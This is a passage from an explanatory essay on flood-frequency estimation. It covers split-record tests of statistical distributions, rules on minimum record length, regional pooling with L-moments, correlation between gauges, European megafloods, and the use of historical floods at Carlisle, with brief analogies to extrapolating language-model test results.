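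With 1,040 years of record, the choice of distribution mattered more. The Gumbel and GEV estimates still differed by 3 to 14 percent for the 100-year flood and by 5 to 26 percent for the 1,000-year flood, excluding one station where the Gumbel distribution did not fit the long record. Short records had confidence intervals too wide to show this difference. With the long record, the intervals for the 1,000-year flood had little overlap, and Taylor warned that a long record can give a false impression of accuracy if the distribution is wrong. At three of the six stations, the best-fitting distribution changed when the record grew from a few decades to 1,040 years.

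A simulated record can also misrepresent the river. Taylor's best-fitting estimates of the 100-year flood from the full simulation ranged from 31 percent below to 12 percent above the estimates from measured flows. Some of that gap is sampling error in the measurements, which covered only 20 to 56 years, but simulating more years would not remove any error that comes from the two models.

### Fitting half a record and scoring the other half

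None of these experiments checks an estimate against floods that the hydrologist did not use to make it. The US government had reason to want such a check in the 1960s, when federal agencies used different methods and sometimes gave the public conflicting numbers for the same place. *Uniform Flood-Frequency Estimating Methods for Federal Agencies* (Benson, 1968) describes a comparison in which agencies applied six methods to the same ten records of 40 to 97 years. For the Llano River in Texas, with 51 years of data, estimates of the 100-year flood ranged from about 214,000 to 5.3 million cubic feet per second. Two agencies using nominally the same method, the log-Gumbel, differed by nearly a factor of two.

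The statistical consultants were not surprised and said that the estimates all lay within the range of uncertainty at long return periods. The group judged curves mainly by how well they fit the data, and it recommended the log-Pearson Type III distribution.

A later study at the University of Texas showed how misleading that criterion can be. USGS summarizes it in Bulletin 17B, the 1982 edition of the federal manual. The researchers took 300 stations with 14,200 years of record between them. They fitted eight methods to half of each record and counted how often floods in the other half exceeded the estimates. They also fitted each method to the complete records and counted the stations with a flood above the fitted 1,000-year level. With 14,200 years of data, about 14 floods should exceed a true 1,000-year level. Five of the methods did as follows:

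| Method | Stations with a flood above the 1,000-year level, complete record | Reserved years above the "100-year flood" | Reserved years above the "1,000-year flood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pearson Type III, skew from the station | 14 | 2.3 percent | 1.05 percent |
| Log-Pearson Type III, skew from the region | 20 | 1.7 percent | 0.45 percent |
| Log-normal | 18 | 1.5 percent | 0.41 percent |
| Gumbel (maximum likelihood) | 77 | 3.2 percent | 1.09 percent |
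| Log-Gumbel | 1 | 0.23 percent | 0.01 percent |

The log-Pearson distribution with the station's own skew got a perfect score on the complete records, but on the reserved halves, floods exceeded its 1,000-year estimate about ten times as often as they should have. When a record contains a huge flood, the skew bends the curve up to meet it, so the flood no longer looks surprising. When the huge flood is in the other half, the curve stays too low. Fixing the skew at zero, which gives the log-normal distribution, worked better on these records than estimating the skew from about 23 years of data.

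The two best methods did nearly as well as could be expected. Even for a normal distribution, where only the mean and standard deviation are uncertain, the expected probability for a 1 percent flood estimated from 23 years is 1.6 percent. The corresponding figures were 1.5 percent for the log-normal method and 1.7 percent for the regional-skew method.

The researchers also repeated the exercise with samples of 5 and 10 years. USGS gives those results as multiples of the theoretical correction for normal data. Converted back into frequencies, the results for the regional-skew method are:

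| Years fitted | Estimated flood | Extrapolation ratio (T/N) | Reserved years above the estimate | Times as often as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 100-year | 4 | 1.7 percent | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100-year | 10 | 2.9 percent | 2.9 |
| 5 | 100-year | 20 | 4.8 percent | 4.8 |
| 23 | 1,000-year | 43 | 0.45 percent | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,000-year | 100 | 1.1 percent | 11 |
| 5 | 1,000-year | 200 | 2.4 percent | 24 |

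Uncertainty about the mean and standard deviation explains the 100-year results, within the study's own sampling error. It does not fully explain the 1,000-year results from 10 and 23 years of record, where the excess was about one and a half times what the theory predicts. Some of the remainder may be chance, but a slightly wrong tail would also produce it.

These averages come from hundreds of stations, and a single station would have shown almost nothing. A reserved half of 23 years has a 79 percent chance of containing no flood above the true 100-year level, so even a perfect method would usually have no exceedances, and any exceedance would make it seem to have failed badly. For the 1,000-year flood, the roughly 7,000 reserved years from the whole country should contain only seven exceedances. The researchers concluded that split-record tests need more than 300 records of about 50 years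 each to be definitive.

They also measured consistency by estimating the probability of a record's largest flood from each half of the record and comparing the two estimates. The smaller estimate was typically about a quarter of the larger with the station's own skew and about three quarters with the regional skew. The log-Gumbel was slightly more consistent still, but its "100-year flood" was closer to a 430-year flood, so consistency, like a converging median, does not guarantee accuracy.

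### Minimum record lengths

Bulletin 17B sets 10 years as the minimum record for statistical analysis. This minimum is best understood as a convention, because the errors in the split-record results shrink steadily as the record goes from 5 to 10 to 23 years, with no sign of a threshold at 10. By the results of Benson's experiment, it takes 12 years of record just to estimate the mean annual flood within 25 percent. Bulletin 17B itself puts a low value on a 10-year record. When nobody has measured the accuracy of a regional estimate of the 100-year flood, it assumes that the estimate is as good as 10 years of data at the site.

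The manual therefore calls for more evidence when the record is short. To estimate the 100-year flood from 10 to 24 years of record, a hydrologist should also compare the river with similar ones and estimate floods from rainfall. With 25 to 50 years, only the comparison needs to be added, and with more than 50, the record is enough by itself. For anything rarer than the 100-year flood, the manual calls for all three kinds of analysis, however long the record is. These ranges are also judgments, but the experiments support using more evidence when records are shorter.

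Requiring a minimum number of years of data does not limit how far anyone extrapolates from them. The St. Johns River Water Management District in Florida published flood estimates, including the 500-year flood, for 62 sites with 10 or more years of data. For a site with only 10 years, the extrapolation ratio is 50.

Other rules limit the ratio directly. In 1942, a committee of the Boston Society of Civil Engineers advised against extending a curve much beyond the period of record, which means a ratio of about 1. Hu and colleagues trace a more generous limit to work that Benson published in 1963 and to Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, which used it in 1975: estimates are reliable only up to twice the record length. Under this rule, the 100-year flood needs 50 years of data. (Hydrologists who pool records ask instead for five station-years per year of return period, and some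 agencies set limits by type of data.)

The factor of two is simple to apply, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed accuracy. On a Gumbel river as variable as Benson's, a 20-year flood estimated from 10 years of records has a standard error of about 17 percent. A 100-year flood estimated from 50 years has the same ratio but a standard error of about 8 percent. A rule for equal accuracy would have to allow larger ratios for longer records, at least while the hydrologist could trust the distribution. The factor of two makes more sense as protection against choosing the wrong distribution, because the curves that fit the data have not diverged much at a return period of twice the record length.

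Hu and colleagues quote a general minimum of 30 years from an earlier study, but estimates do not become reliable at that length. Their own figure of 35 years comes from an experiment, but it applies to the median.

A developer who kept to the factor of two could use 3,000 sampled prompts to forecast the worst of 6,000 queries. The largest ratio in the split-record study was 200, and at that ratio floods exceeded the estimate 24 times as often as intended. Even a ratio of 200 would only extend a forecast from 3,000 prompts to 600,000 queries.

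## Pooling records from many rivers

Benson's experiment showed that a short record contains few large floods, so hydrologists often combine data from many rivers. Twenty rivers with 30 years of records each have 600 annual peaks together, and about six of those should be above the 100-year level of their own river.

Pooling assumes that large floods have the same relation to ordinary floods on every river in the pool. It works best when the rivers flood independently of one another. Neither condition holds exactly, so hydrologists have to judge how far a pool can depart from them before a river's own record gives a better estimate.

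### The index-flood method

Dalrymple's manual sets out the index-flood method, which USGS used to estimate floods at any point on a stream, with or without a gauge. The index flood is a typical flood at the site, usually the mean annual flood. The method has four steps:

1. Divide every annual peak by the mean annual flood at its gauge. A peak of 3,000 cubic feet per second becomes 1.5 on a river whose mean annual flood is 2,000, and so does a peak of 300 on a river whose mean is 200.
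2. Test whether the gauges could share one growth curve, and drop or regroup those that could not.
3. Combine the rescaled records into a single growth curve, g(T), which gives the T-year flood as a multiple of the index flood.
4. Multiply g(T) by the mean annual flood at the site of interest.

The estimate is therefore

x_T = x̄ × g(T)

where x̄ is the site's own mean annual flood. Suppose that the growth curve is 1.6 at 10 years, 2.7 at 100 years and 4.2 at 1,000 years. A river with a mean annual flood of 2,000 cubic feet per second then has a 10-year flood of 3,200, a 100-year flood of 5,400 and a 1,000-year flood of 8,400. If the site has no gauge, the engineer measures its drainage area on a map and reads the mean annual flood from a second curve, which relates mean floods to drainage area and sometimes to other features of the basin.

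Even a short record gives a fairly good estimate of a river's mean annual flood, so the method takes only that from the river's own record and the rest of the curve from the pooled records.

### Testing whether rivers belong together

Dalrymple's homogeneity test uses the 10-year flood. The hydrologist divides each gauge's 10-year flood by its mean annual flood and averages this ratio over the region. Multiplying the average ratio by a gauge's mean annual flood gives a regional estimate of that gauge's 10-year flood. The hydrologist then reads the return period of this estimated flow from the gauge's own frequency curve. If the rivers share a growth curve, the return periods from the different gauges should scatter around 10 years.

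The test allows more scatter for shorter records. With y = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)), as in the Gumbel formulas, a return period of 10 years corresponds to y = 2.25, and a gauge with N years of data passes if its y lies within

2.25 ± 6.33/√N

For 30 years of data, that means any return period from about 3.5 to 31 years.

These limits are far too wide. They are based on how much the number of peaks above the 10-year level varies between records of N years, but a curve fitted to all of the peaks varies much less than that count. Hosking and Wallis (1997), in *Regional Frequency Analysis*, call the calculation behind the limits invalid and credit a 1995 paper by Fill and Stedinger with correcting it. For a region of Gumbel rivers as variable as Benson's, where the standard deviation of the peaks is 0.44 times their mean, the limits for curves fitted by maximum likelihood work out to about 2.25 ± 2.1/√N,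 or 7 to 14 years for a 30-year record. Under the original limits, a river whose peaks had a standard deviation anywhere from 0.26 to 1.4 times their mean would typically pass, so passing was weak evidence that a river belonged in the pool.

The test also doesn't compare floods rarer than the 10-year flood. Two rivers can have similar 10-year floods but very different 1,000-year floods if one river's flood distribution has a heavier tail.

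### L-moments

Hosking and Wallis developed the modern version of the method, which summarizes each record by its L-moments. Like the mean, standard deviation and skewness, these describe the average, spread and asymmetry of the record, but they use differences between ranked values rather than squares or cubes, so one huge peak distorts them less. The ordinary sample skewness also can't exceed √N, so its value for a record of 20 peaks is at most 4.47, even if the river's true skewness is 6.9.

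The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean. The second is half the expected gap between two randomly chosen annual peaks:

λ₂ = ½ E(larger − smaller)

For the third, take three random peaks and compare the gap above the middle one with the gap below it:

λ₃ = ⅓ E(largest − 2 × middle + smallest)

If the upper gap is usually wider, the distribution has a long upper tail and λ₃ is positive. The fourth L-moment, λ₄, uses sets of four to measure how far the extremes spread compared with the middle two values. Three ratios of these L-moments describe the distribution without units. The L-CV is λ₂/λ₁, the L-skewness is λ₃/λ₂ and the L-kurtosis is λ₄/λ₂.

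A record of just three peaks, 100, 150 and 300, shows the arithmetic. The mean is 183. The gaps between pairs are 50, 150 and 200, with an average of 133, so λ₂ is 67 and the L-CV is 0.36. The third L-moment is (300 − 300 + 100)/3, or 33, so the L-skewness is 0.5. For longer records nobody needs to list every pair and triple. With the peaks ranked from smallest to largest, and x_j as the jth, the hydrologist computes

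b₁ = (1/N) Σ x_j (j − 1)/(N − 1)

b₂ = (1/N) Σ x_j (j − 1)(j − 2)/((N − 1)(N − 2))

and then λ₂ = 2b₁ − λ₁ and λ₃ = 6b₂ − 6b₁ + λ₁.

Stedinger and colleagues note that sample values of the L-CV and L-skewness are almost unbiased, while the ordinary CV and skewness are biased and highly variable in small samples. L-skewness also determines the GEV's shape parameter. It is 0.17 for every Gumbel distribution, about 0.25 when the shape is 0.12, and about 0.30 when the shape is 0.2. Averaging L-skewness over many rivers therefore helps estimate the shape, which no single record can determine precisely. The mathematics isn't specific to rivers, and Hosking and Wallis recommend the approach for any set of similar samples, such as measurements on similar industrial products. Pooling test results across language models or behaviors would apply the same idea.

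### Discordant sites and mixed regions

Before pooling anything, Hosking and Wallis look for sites that stand out. They treat each site's L-CV, L-skewness and L-kurtosis as a point u_i in three-dimensional space and measure its distance from the average point ū. For K sites, the discordancy is

D_i = (K/3)(u_i − ū)ᵀ A⁻¹ (u_i − ū)

where A is the sum of (u_i − ū)(u_i − ū)ᵀ over all sites. The matrix A allows for the way the three ratios vary together, so a site where all three are high may be less discordant than a site with an odd combination. The average of D_i is always 1, and in a group of 15 or more sites, a value above 3 calls for a closer look.

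Two rivers in Florida had high discordancy for different reasons. Catfish Creek near Lake Wales scored 3.88 among 18 small basins in the southeastern United States. Its mean annual flood was only 90 cubic feet per second, while basins of similar size had means in the thousands. Its peaks also seemed to decline over time, and three years were missing. Hosking and Wallis thought there was some reason to distrust this record. The Choctawhatchee River at Caryville scored 3.38 in a group of large basins, but only because of one enormous flood in 1929. That flood was real, and the Flint River, 150 miles away, had its largest flood on record in the same year. Dropping the Choctawhatchee because its record was unusual would discard the kind of flood that pooling is supposed to capture.

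The next step is to test the group as a whole. Even identical rivers will have different L-CVs in 30-year samples, so the question is whether the spread is larger than chance would produce. Hosking and Wallis measure it by

V = √(Σ N_i (t_i − t̄)² / Σ N_i)

where t_i is the L-CV of site i, N_i is its record length and t̄ is the average L-CV, weighted by record length. They then simulate about 500 regions in which every site has the same growth curve and the real record lengths, and compute V for each. The heterogeneity measure is

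H = (V − average simulated V) / (standard deviation of simulated V)

They call a region acceptably homogeneous if H is below 1, possibly heterogeneous from 1 to 2, and definitely heterogeneous above 2. For annual precipitation at 19 sites in the North Cascades, V was 0.01044. The simulated values of V averaged 0.00948 with a standard deviation of 0.00156, so H was 0.62 and the sites could be pooled.

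The result is meaningful only if the hydrologist chose the group without looking at the flood data. Picking rivers with similar L-CVs can produce a low H even when the similarity is due to chance. Hosking and Wallis therefore group sites by features such as drainage area, altitude, rainfall and soil, and keep the flood statistics for the test. Rivers in a pool need not be neighbors. Even the two branches above a confluence may have quite different growth curves from each other and from the river below.

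H is also less likely to reveal differences between sites when the group is small. In one set of simulations, half the sites had an L-CV of 0.17 and half had 0.23. With 20 sites, H averaged 3.0, which would usually have led a hydrologist to split the group. With only two sites, it averaged 1.3, although the L-CVs differed by the same amount.

Once a group passes, the hydrologist averages the L-moment ratios, again weighting by record length, and picks a distribution. Three-parameter distributions can all match the average L-CV and L-skewness, so Hosking and Wallis compare them by L-kurtosis. They divide the gap between a distribution's L-kurtosis and the regional average (with a small correction for bias) by the standard deviation of that average in simulations, and accept the distribution if the result is between −1.64 and 1.64. If several pass, they advise choosing the one whose estimates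 hold up best when the true distribution is somewhat different, even if another fits more closely. If the test gives no clear answer, they suggest distributions with four or five parameters, which a pool has enough data to support, unlike a single 30-year record.

### How much pooling helps

Hosking and Wallis tested the method on simulated regions of 15 sites with 30 years of data each. Every site had a GEV distribution. In the uniform region, the L-CV and L-skewness were 0.25 everywhere. In the mixed region, both rose steadily from 0.20 at the first site to 0.30 at the last, so that the growth curve at 100 years was 48 percent higher at one end of the region than at the other. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) as a percentage of the true flood:

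| Estimate | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's own record | 11.8 | 26.9 | 56.8 |
| Pool, uniform region | 9.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Pool, mixed region | 10.2 | 15.7 | 23.0 |

By the square-root rule, a single river would need about 180 years of record to match the uniform pool's 11 percent error for the 100-year flood. Pooling improves the 10-year flood estimate only slightly, because most of the remaining error comes from estimating the local mean annual flood, which pooling does not improve. In the uniform region, the growth curve had an error of only 1.3 percent for the 10-year flood and 5.7 percent for the 100-year flood.

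This also explains why very large pools are not much better than moderate ones. In a similar set of uniform regions, going from 6 sites to 21 reduced the error in the estimated 100-year flood only from 8.7 to 7.9 percent. Hosking and Wallis see little benefit in using more than about 20 sites, except for floods rarer than the 1,000-year flood.

Simulations by a method's own developers deserve some suspicion, but the University of Texas study used real rivers, and its better results with regional skews support the same conclusion.

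Pooling does much less to reduce the error from choosing the wrong distribution. When Hosking and Wallis fitted a Gumbel distribution to the uniform region, whose true tail was heavier, the pooled estimates of the 1,000-year flood were 22 percent too low on average. Their typical error was 23.6 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a Gumbel distribution fitted to one site alone. Fifteen times as much data reduced the error by only two percentage points because nearly all of the pooled error was bias.

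### Rivers that don't belong in the pool

The most obvious objection to pooling is that it replaces a river's own growth curve with an average of other rivers' curves. USGS eventually gave up the index-flood method because, according to the National Academies' *Concepts of Probability in Hydrology*, it failed to capture how a basin's size affects the shape of its frequency curve. Floods on large rivers usually vary less from year to year, relative to their mean, so a growth curve averaged over large and small basins tends to be too flat for small basins and too steep for large ones.

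In the mixed region, the pooled estimate of the 100-year flood was biased by about 10 percent at a typical site, too high at some and too low at others. The bias stayed the same when each site had 60 years of data instead of 30. An estimate from a single river's record keeps improving as the record grows, so it must eventually become more accurate than the pooled one. For the 10-year flood in the mixed region, that happened at around 100 years of record, and it took longer for rarer floods.

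For most gauges, then, pooling reduces scatter enough to justify some bias. Even in the mixed region, the pooled estimate of the 100-year event had 42 percent less error than the single-site estimate. But that figure is an average over sites, and a town needs a good estimate for its own site. In another of Hosking and Wallis's regions, where the annual values varied little, three of the 15 sites had more accurate estimates from their own records, even for the 1,000-year event. All three were at the same end of the region's range.

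Hydrologists can reduce the problem in several ways. They can pool only basins of similar size, which addresses the complaint against the old USGS method. They can also build a separate pool around each river of interest, so that the river is in the middle of its group rather than at the edge. A compromise is to average L-skewness, which is very hard to estimate locally, over a large region and L-CV over a smaller one.

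### Five station-years for every year of return period

A station-year is one year of record at one gauge. Britain's Flood Estimation Handbook (Institute of Hydrology, 1999) recommended pooling about five station-years for each year of the target return period, or about 500 station-years for the 100-year flood. The extrapolation ratio for the whole pool is then 0.2. A pool of that size should contain about five peaks above the 100-year level. If the peaks are independent, the chance that it contains none is less than 1 percent.

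The rule works less well for rarer floods. Estimating the 1,000-year flood requires 5,000 station-years, or about 167 gauges with 30 years each, and a hydrologist can find that many only by including rivers that are less and less like the target. The 100-year and 1,000-year estimates for the same bridge also come from different pools, and so from different growth curves. In 2008 a revision of the British method replaced the rule with a fixed target of 500 station-years for every return period and gave the most similar rivers more weight.

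That was sensible, because large pools add little and can bring in a lot of bias. But it means the 1,000-year flood is again an extrapolation, to a return period twice the number of station-years in the pool. For dams and nuclear plants, no realistic pool is large enough under either version. In the National Academies' example, 100 gauges with 40 years of records each make 4,000 station-years, but engineers may want to estimate floods with return periods of 10,000 to a million years.

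### One storm at every gauge

A pool of records contains less independent evidence than its number of station-years implies, because the storm that gives one river its largest flood in 30 years often does the same to a neighboring river. Some gauges are also upstream of others in the pool, so they record partly the same water.

Suppose that K sites each have annual values with variance σ², and that the average correlation between pairs of sites is ρ. The variance of their mean in a given year is

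(σ²/K)(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The first factor is what independent sites would give. The second comes from the K(K − 1) covariances between different sites, each equal to ρσ² on average. K correlated sites are therefore worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 sites and an average correlation of 0.2, that is 20/4.8, or about 4.2. The 600 station-years shrink to 125. Adding more gauges hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5.

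This calculation is too pessimistic for growth curves, however. It applies to the average size of floods, while a growth curve depends on their spread and skewness. If the data are normally distributed, two sites whose values have a correlation of ρ have sample variances with a correlation of only ρ². Using ρ² in the formula gives a rough figure for spread:

| Average correlation | Effective station-years for the mean | Effective station-years for the spread |
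|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 340 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 150 |

Hosking and Wallis warn that formulas for the effective number of sites have been seriously inaccurate in practice, and that no single number suits every purpose. Their own simulations agree better with the right-hand column. In those simulations, 15 sites with a median correlation of 0.4 were worth about 4 to 6 independent sites for estimating the 100-year flood. The formula gives 2.3 for the mean and 4.6 for the spread.

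They also found that correlation makes pooled estimates more scattered but hardly biases them. At a median correlation of 0.2, similar to that in British flood records, the error of the 100-year flood estimate in the uniform region rose from 11 to 13 percent. Even at 0.8 it was 21.6 percent, below the 26.9 percent for a single site. In a final test with moderate correlation, a mixed region and the wrong distribution, pooled estimates were still more accurate than single-site estimates that used the correct distribution.

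These results depend on how the simulated sites are correlated. Hosking and Wallis mostly used a pattern in which very large floods are no more closely linked than ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment they linked the extremes more strongly, as a big regional storm would, and the estimates got worse. They don't know which pattern fits a given set of rivers, and the records are too short to find out.

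A hydrologist can weaken the correlation by choosing similar rivers that are far enough apart that no single storm can reach them all. But if their records cover the same 30 years, they still share whatever was unusual about the climate of those decades. Records from twenty gauges over 30 years include many storms, but no information about the weather in the century before.

### Could Europe have anticipated its record floods?

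In July 2021, floods on tributaries of the Rhine and on rivers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg killed almost 200 people. Some flows were up to four times larger than anything on record in the region, so no one could have anticipated them by pooling records from neighboring gauges. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) asked in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* whether people could have anticipated them using records from rivers elsewhere in Europe.

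They collected annual peaks from 8,023 gauges, averaging 51 years of data each, and looked for "megafloods" after 1999. A flood qualified if it set the record at its gauge, was an extreme outlier, and had an estimated return period at least three times that of the second-largest flood. The gauge also needed at least 20 earlier years of data. They found 510 such floods in 498 catchments (the areas of land that drain to each gauge).

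For each one, they pretended that the flood had not yet happened. They chose "donor" catchments from the same climatic region of Europe that resembled the target in area, average flood and variability, leaving outliers out of the comparison so that huge floods would not decide which rivers looked similar. Using only donor floods from before the year of the megaflood, they drew an envelope curve:

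log q = a + b log A

Here *q* is the flow per square kilometer and *A* is the catchment area. The researchers estimated the slope *b* from the whole climatic region and set *a* just high enough that no donor flood lay above the line. They then checked whether the megaflood was also below the line.

The envelopes covered the megafloods in 95.5 percent of cases. On the Ahr in Germany, the 2021 flood reached 0.80 cubic meters per second per square kilometer, about half the envelope value of 1.57. The donor floods closest to the envelope included some in Romania, Bulgaria and Serbia. When Bertola and colleagues repeated the test within the periods 1961–1990 and 1991–2020, the envelopes covered 92 and 94 percent of the megafloods.

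This is good evidence that a flood without precedent on one river usually has a precedent on a similar river, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted its size. An envelope can score 100 percent if it is high enough, and these were so high that at least 86 percent of the megafloods were less than three quarters of the envelope value. The Ahr had 590 donors, so its envelope was the upper limit of records spanning roughly 30,000 station-years. Loosening the definition of similarity adds donors, which can only raise the envelope and improve the score.

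Bertola and colleagues accept that the envelope is a possible worst case, and that most flood defenses aren't worth building to withstand it. They recommend it for emergency planning and for checking the safety of very large dams. Unlike a growth curve, which gives a return period for every flood, however uncertain, the envelope doesn't show how often a flood should be expected. A town on the Ahr could have learned from it that such a flood was possible, but not whether to expect one every 200 years or every 20,000.

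## What longer records and old floods show

No river gauge has enough years of data to tell a 200-year flood from a 20,000-year flood. Most US streamgages date from after 1900, but some rain gauges are older. People have also left marks and written accounts of floods that nobody measured, and sediment and trees hold traces of even older floods.

### Tail shape in century-long rainfall records

Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, searched thousands of rain gauge records from Europe and the United States and found 169 with at least 100 years of data. The longest, from Florence, has 154 years. Each record gives the heaviest one-day rainfall of every year, and the 169 records total 18,065 station-years.

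When a GEV distribution was fitted to each record, the shape parameter was positive for 91 percent of records by maximum likelihood and 92 percent by L-moments, and it averaged 0.10 with both methods. If yearly maximum rainfall followed a Gumbel distribution, only about half of the estimates should have been positive.

Most of the apparent differences in tail heaviness between gauges could be chance. The maximum likelihood estimates of the shape ranged from −0.06 to 0.30, but when Koutsoyiannis simulated 169 records with the same lengths as the real ones and a shape of 0.103 everywhere, the estimates varied almost as much. So even a century of data is too short to distinguish one place's tail from another's.

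That result made it reasonable to divide each record by its mean and pool them all. A Gumbel curve fitted to the pooled record was clearly too low for return periods above about 50 years. The gap grows at longer return periods. For Athens, which has 143 years of data, the Gumbel estimate of the 20,000-year rainfall is half the GEV estimate.

Koutsoyiannis recommends a shape of 0.15 for all the regions studied. Four ways of fitting the pooled record gave 0.09, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15, and the recommendation uses the highest because it follows the largest values most closely. An engineer who cares mainly about huge storms would probably do the same. But only about 36 of the 18,065 values lie above the 500-year level, and some of those may come from one storm that hit several gauges. The disagreement among the four methods also suggests that the GEV doesn't quite fit the data.

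Later surveys used many more gauges and found somewhat lighter tails. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) describes one by Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis that covered 15,137 records of 40 to 163 years. Its analysis allowed the shape parameter to differ between locations instead of using one value everywhere. After a correction for record length, the shape parameter had a mean of 0.114 and a standard deviation of 0.045.

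Serinaldi and Kilsby cut 113 rainfall records, each running from 1900 to 2011, into pieces of 10 to 110 years. They fitted the days of very heavy rain in each season instead of the yearly maxima, which in theory gives the same shape parameter. The average estimated shape parameter rose as the pieces got longer, and leveled off at values between 0.06 in winter and 0.10 in spring. Simulated records with those long-run shapes reproduced the real estimates at every length, while simulations with an average shape of zero gave estimates that were consistently too low.

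The three studies agree that the tail of daily rainfall is usually heavier than a Gumbel tail, with a typical shape parameter between 0.06 and 0.15. The earlier example used 0.1, which turned a Gumbel "million-year" level into a 5,900-year one. That value is realistic for rain, but rivers may differ because soil, snow and storage all affect how rain becomes a flood.

### Why short records look Gumbel

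Hydrologists found the Gumbel distribution satisfactory for decades, even though heavy tails appear to be common. One reason is that a Gumbel curve and a moderately heavy-tailed one are close together at return periods below 50 years, where a short record has nearly all its data.

The usual fitting methods made the problem worse. In the theoretical part of *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, Koutsoyiannis simulated short records from a GEV with a true shape parameter of 0.15. The method of moments, which relies on the sample skewness, gave an average shape of about zero from 20 years of data and 0.03 from 50 years. Most short records miss the largest storms, so their skewness is too low. L-moments had much less bias.

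Statistical tests often miss that the Gumbel distribution is wrong when records are short. When Koutsoyiannis applied a standard test based on L-moments to 10,000 simulated records, it failed to reject the Gumbel distribution for 80 percent of the 20-year records and 62 percent of the 50-year records. With records this short, a hydrologist who uses the Gumbel distribution unless a test rejects it will usually keep it, even when it is wrong. The same effect appears in real data from Athens, where the full record has a heavy tail but small parts of it look Gumbel.

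The theoretical case for the Gumbel distribution is also weaker than it seems. The maxima of many common distributions converge to it, but sometimes very slowly. For one plausible distribution of storm sizes, Koutsoyiannis found that the distribution of the largest of a million storms still differs visibly from a Gumbel distribution, and the annual maximum is the largest of perhaps 10 to 100 storms.

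Changing conditions can also produce a heavy tail. In another simulation, a quarter of the storms came from a wet regime and were on average three times as large as those from the dry regime. A GEV fitted to 4,000 yearly maxima from this mixture had a shape of 0.20, whereas maxima from a single unchanging regime were close to a Gumbel distribution.

This is a simple case of a mixed population. Nearly all of the very rarest storms come from the wet regime, and that regime alone has a Gumbel tail, so the mixture's shape parameter must return to zero far enough into the tail. Even 4,000 years of data describe the tail only over the range they cover, and a hydrologist who extended the fitted curve to a million years would overestimate the storm.

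### How a likelihood uses old floods

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a candidate flood curve. Each gauged year contributes f(x), the probability density at the measured peak. Years before the gauge can contribute too, even without measured peaks.

Suppose that a town has kept a chronicle for 300 years, and that it mentions only two floods in the market square, which the river reaches at a flow X. In each of the other 298 years, the peak must have stayed below X. The probability of that in any one year is F(X). If marks on a wall show that the two floods had flows of y₁ and y₂, the likelihood is proportional to

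F(X)^298 × f(y₁) × f(y₂) × f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_N)

where x₁ to x_N are the gauged peaks. If the chronicle doesn't say how high a flood was, 1 − F(X) replaces its f(y). If the flow was somewhere between a lower and an upper bound, F(upper) − F(lower) replaces it.

The quiet years are surprisingly informative. The table shows what to expect if the square is at the level of the 50-year, 150-year or 1,000-year flood:

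| True level of the square | Chance of no flood there in 50 gauged years | Chance of exactly two floods there in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50-year flood | 36 percent | 4 percent |
| 150-year flood | 72 percent | 27 percent |
| 1,000-year flood | 95 percent | 3 percent |

Fifty gauged years without a flood in the square would not be surprising in any of the three cases. The chronicle makes the first and third cases much less plausible than the second.

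All of this holds only if the chronicle recorded every flood that reached the square. Hydrologists use the term "perception threshold" for the level above which a source records every flood. A single journal entry about a flood 1,000 years ago adds little, because nobody knows in how many of the years since then someone would have recorded a flood if one had happened.

### Two centuries of floods at Carlisle

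In *Defining the hundred year flood*, Parkes and Demeritt (2016) applied this method to the River Eden at Carlisle, a city of about 100,000 people in northwest England. The gauge there opened in 1967 and had recorded 46 annual peaks by 2012. The largest, in January 2005, reached 1,516 cubic meters per second and flooded much of the city.

The researchers also added 21 floods from 1800 to 1966. Residents had marked flood heights on the Eden Bridge since it was built in 1815, and the researchers checked these marks against newspapers and a gauge kept by the city council. The smallest of the 21 floods was about 893 cubic meters per second, so they set the perception threshold at 900.

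Converting the old flood heights into flows was harder. Since the 1960s, engineers have built flood defenses and replaced some of the bridge's arches with an embankment, so the same flow now produces a higher water level. In a simulation of the 2005 flood without these changes, the water at the bridge was about 0.3 meters lower. Parkes and Demeritt therefore added 97 cubic meters per second to their estimates of the old floods. For the flood of 1809, when the river may still have had a second branch, they used only broad upper and lower bounds.

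They then fitted a GEV by a Bayesian method. It starts by treating a wide range of parameter values as equally plausible, then weights each combination by its likelihood, with allowances for errors in the flows and the threshold. These are the results in cubic meters per second, with 95 percent intervals:

| Flood | Standard British software, gauge only | Bayesian model, gauge only | Bayesian model, gauge and old floods |
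|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 617 (558 to 678) | 623 (562 to 690) | 621 (574 to 670) |
| 100-year | 1,400 (1,056 to 1,983) | 1,471 (1,178 to 2,200) | 1,341 (1,177 to 1,631) |
| 1,000-year | 1,876 (1,123 to 3,295) | 2,000 (1,421 to 4,020) | 1,766 (1,405 to 2,588) |

Adding the old floods lowered the Bayesian estimate of the 100-year flood by 9 percent and narrowed its interval by 56 percent. Almost all of the narrowing was at the upper end, because 167 years without a flood as large as the one in 2005 made the heaviest tails implausible. Compared with the standard software's results, the Bayesian estimate with the old floods was 4 percent lower and its interval was 51 percent narrower, but this comparison is less fair because the method differs as well as the data.

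By the square-root rule, the gauge would have needed about 230 years of data to narrow the interval as much as the old floods did, which is slightly more than the period since 1800. This comparison slightly overstates the value of the old floods, because an interval also shrinks when the estimated tail becomes lighter. The tail is still uncertain, with an estimated shape of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so two centuries of evidence can't rule out either a Gumbel tail (shape 0) or the 0.15 that Koutsoyiannis recommends for rainfall.

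At Carlisle, random errors in individual old floods made little difference to the 100-year estimate unless the errors were very large. The correction added to the old floods mattered most, because an error in it is shared by all 20 floods and doesn't partly cancel as random errors do. The perception threshold also had a clear effect. Hosking and Wallis warned in 1986 that biased historical data could make flood estimates worse, and the Carlisle results suggest checking the correction and the threshold for such bias.

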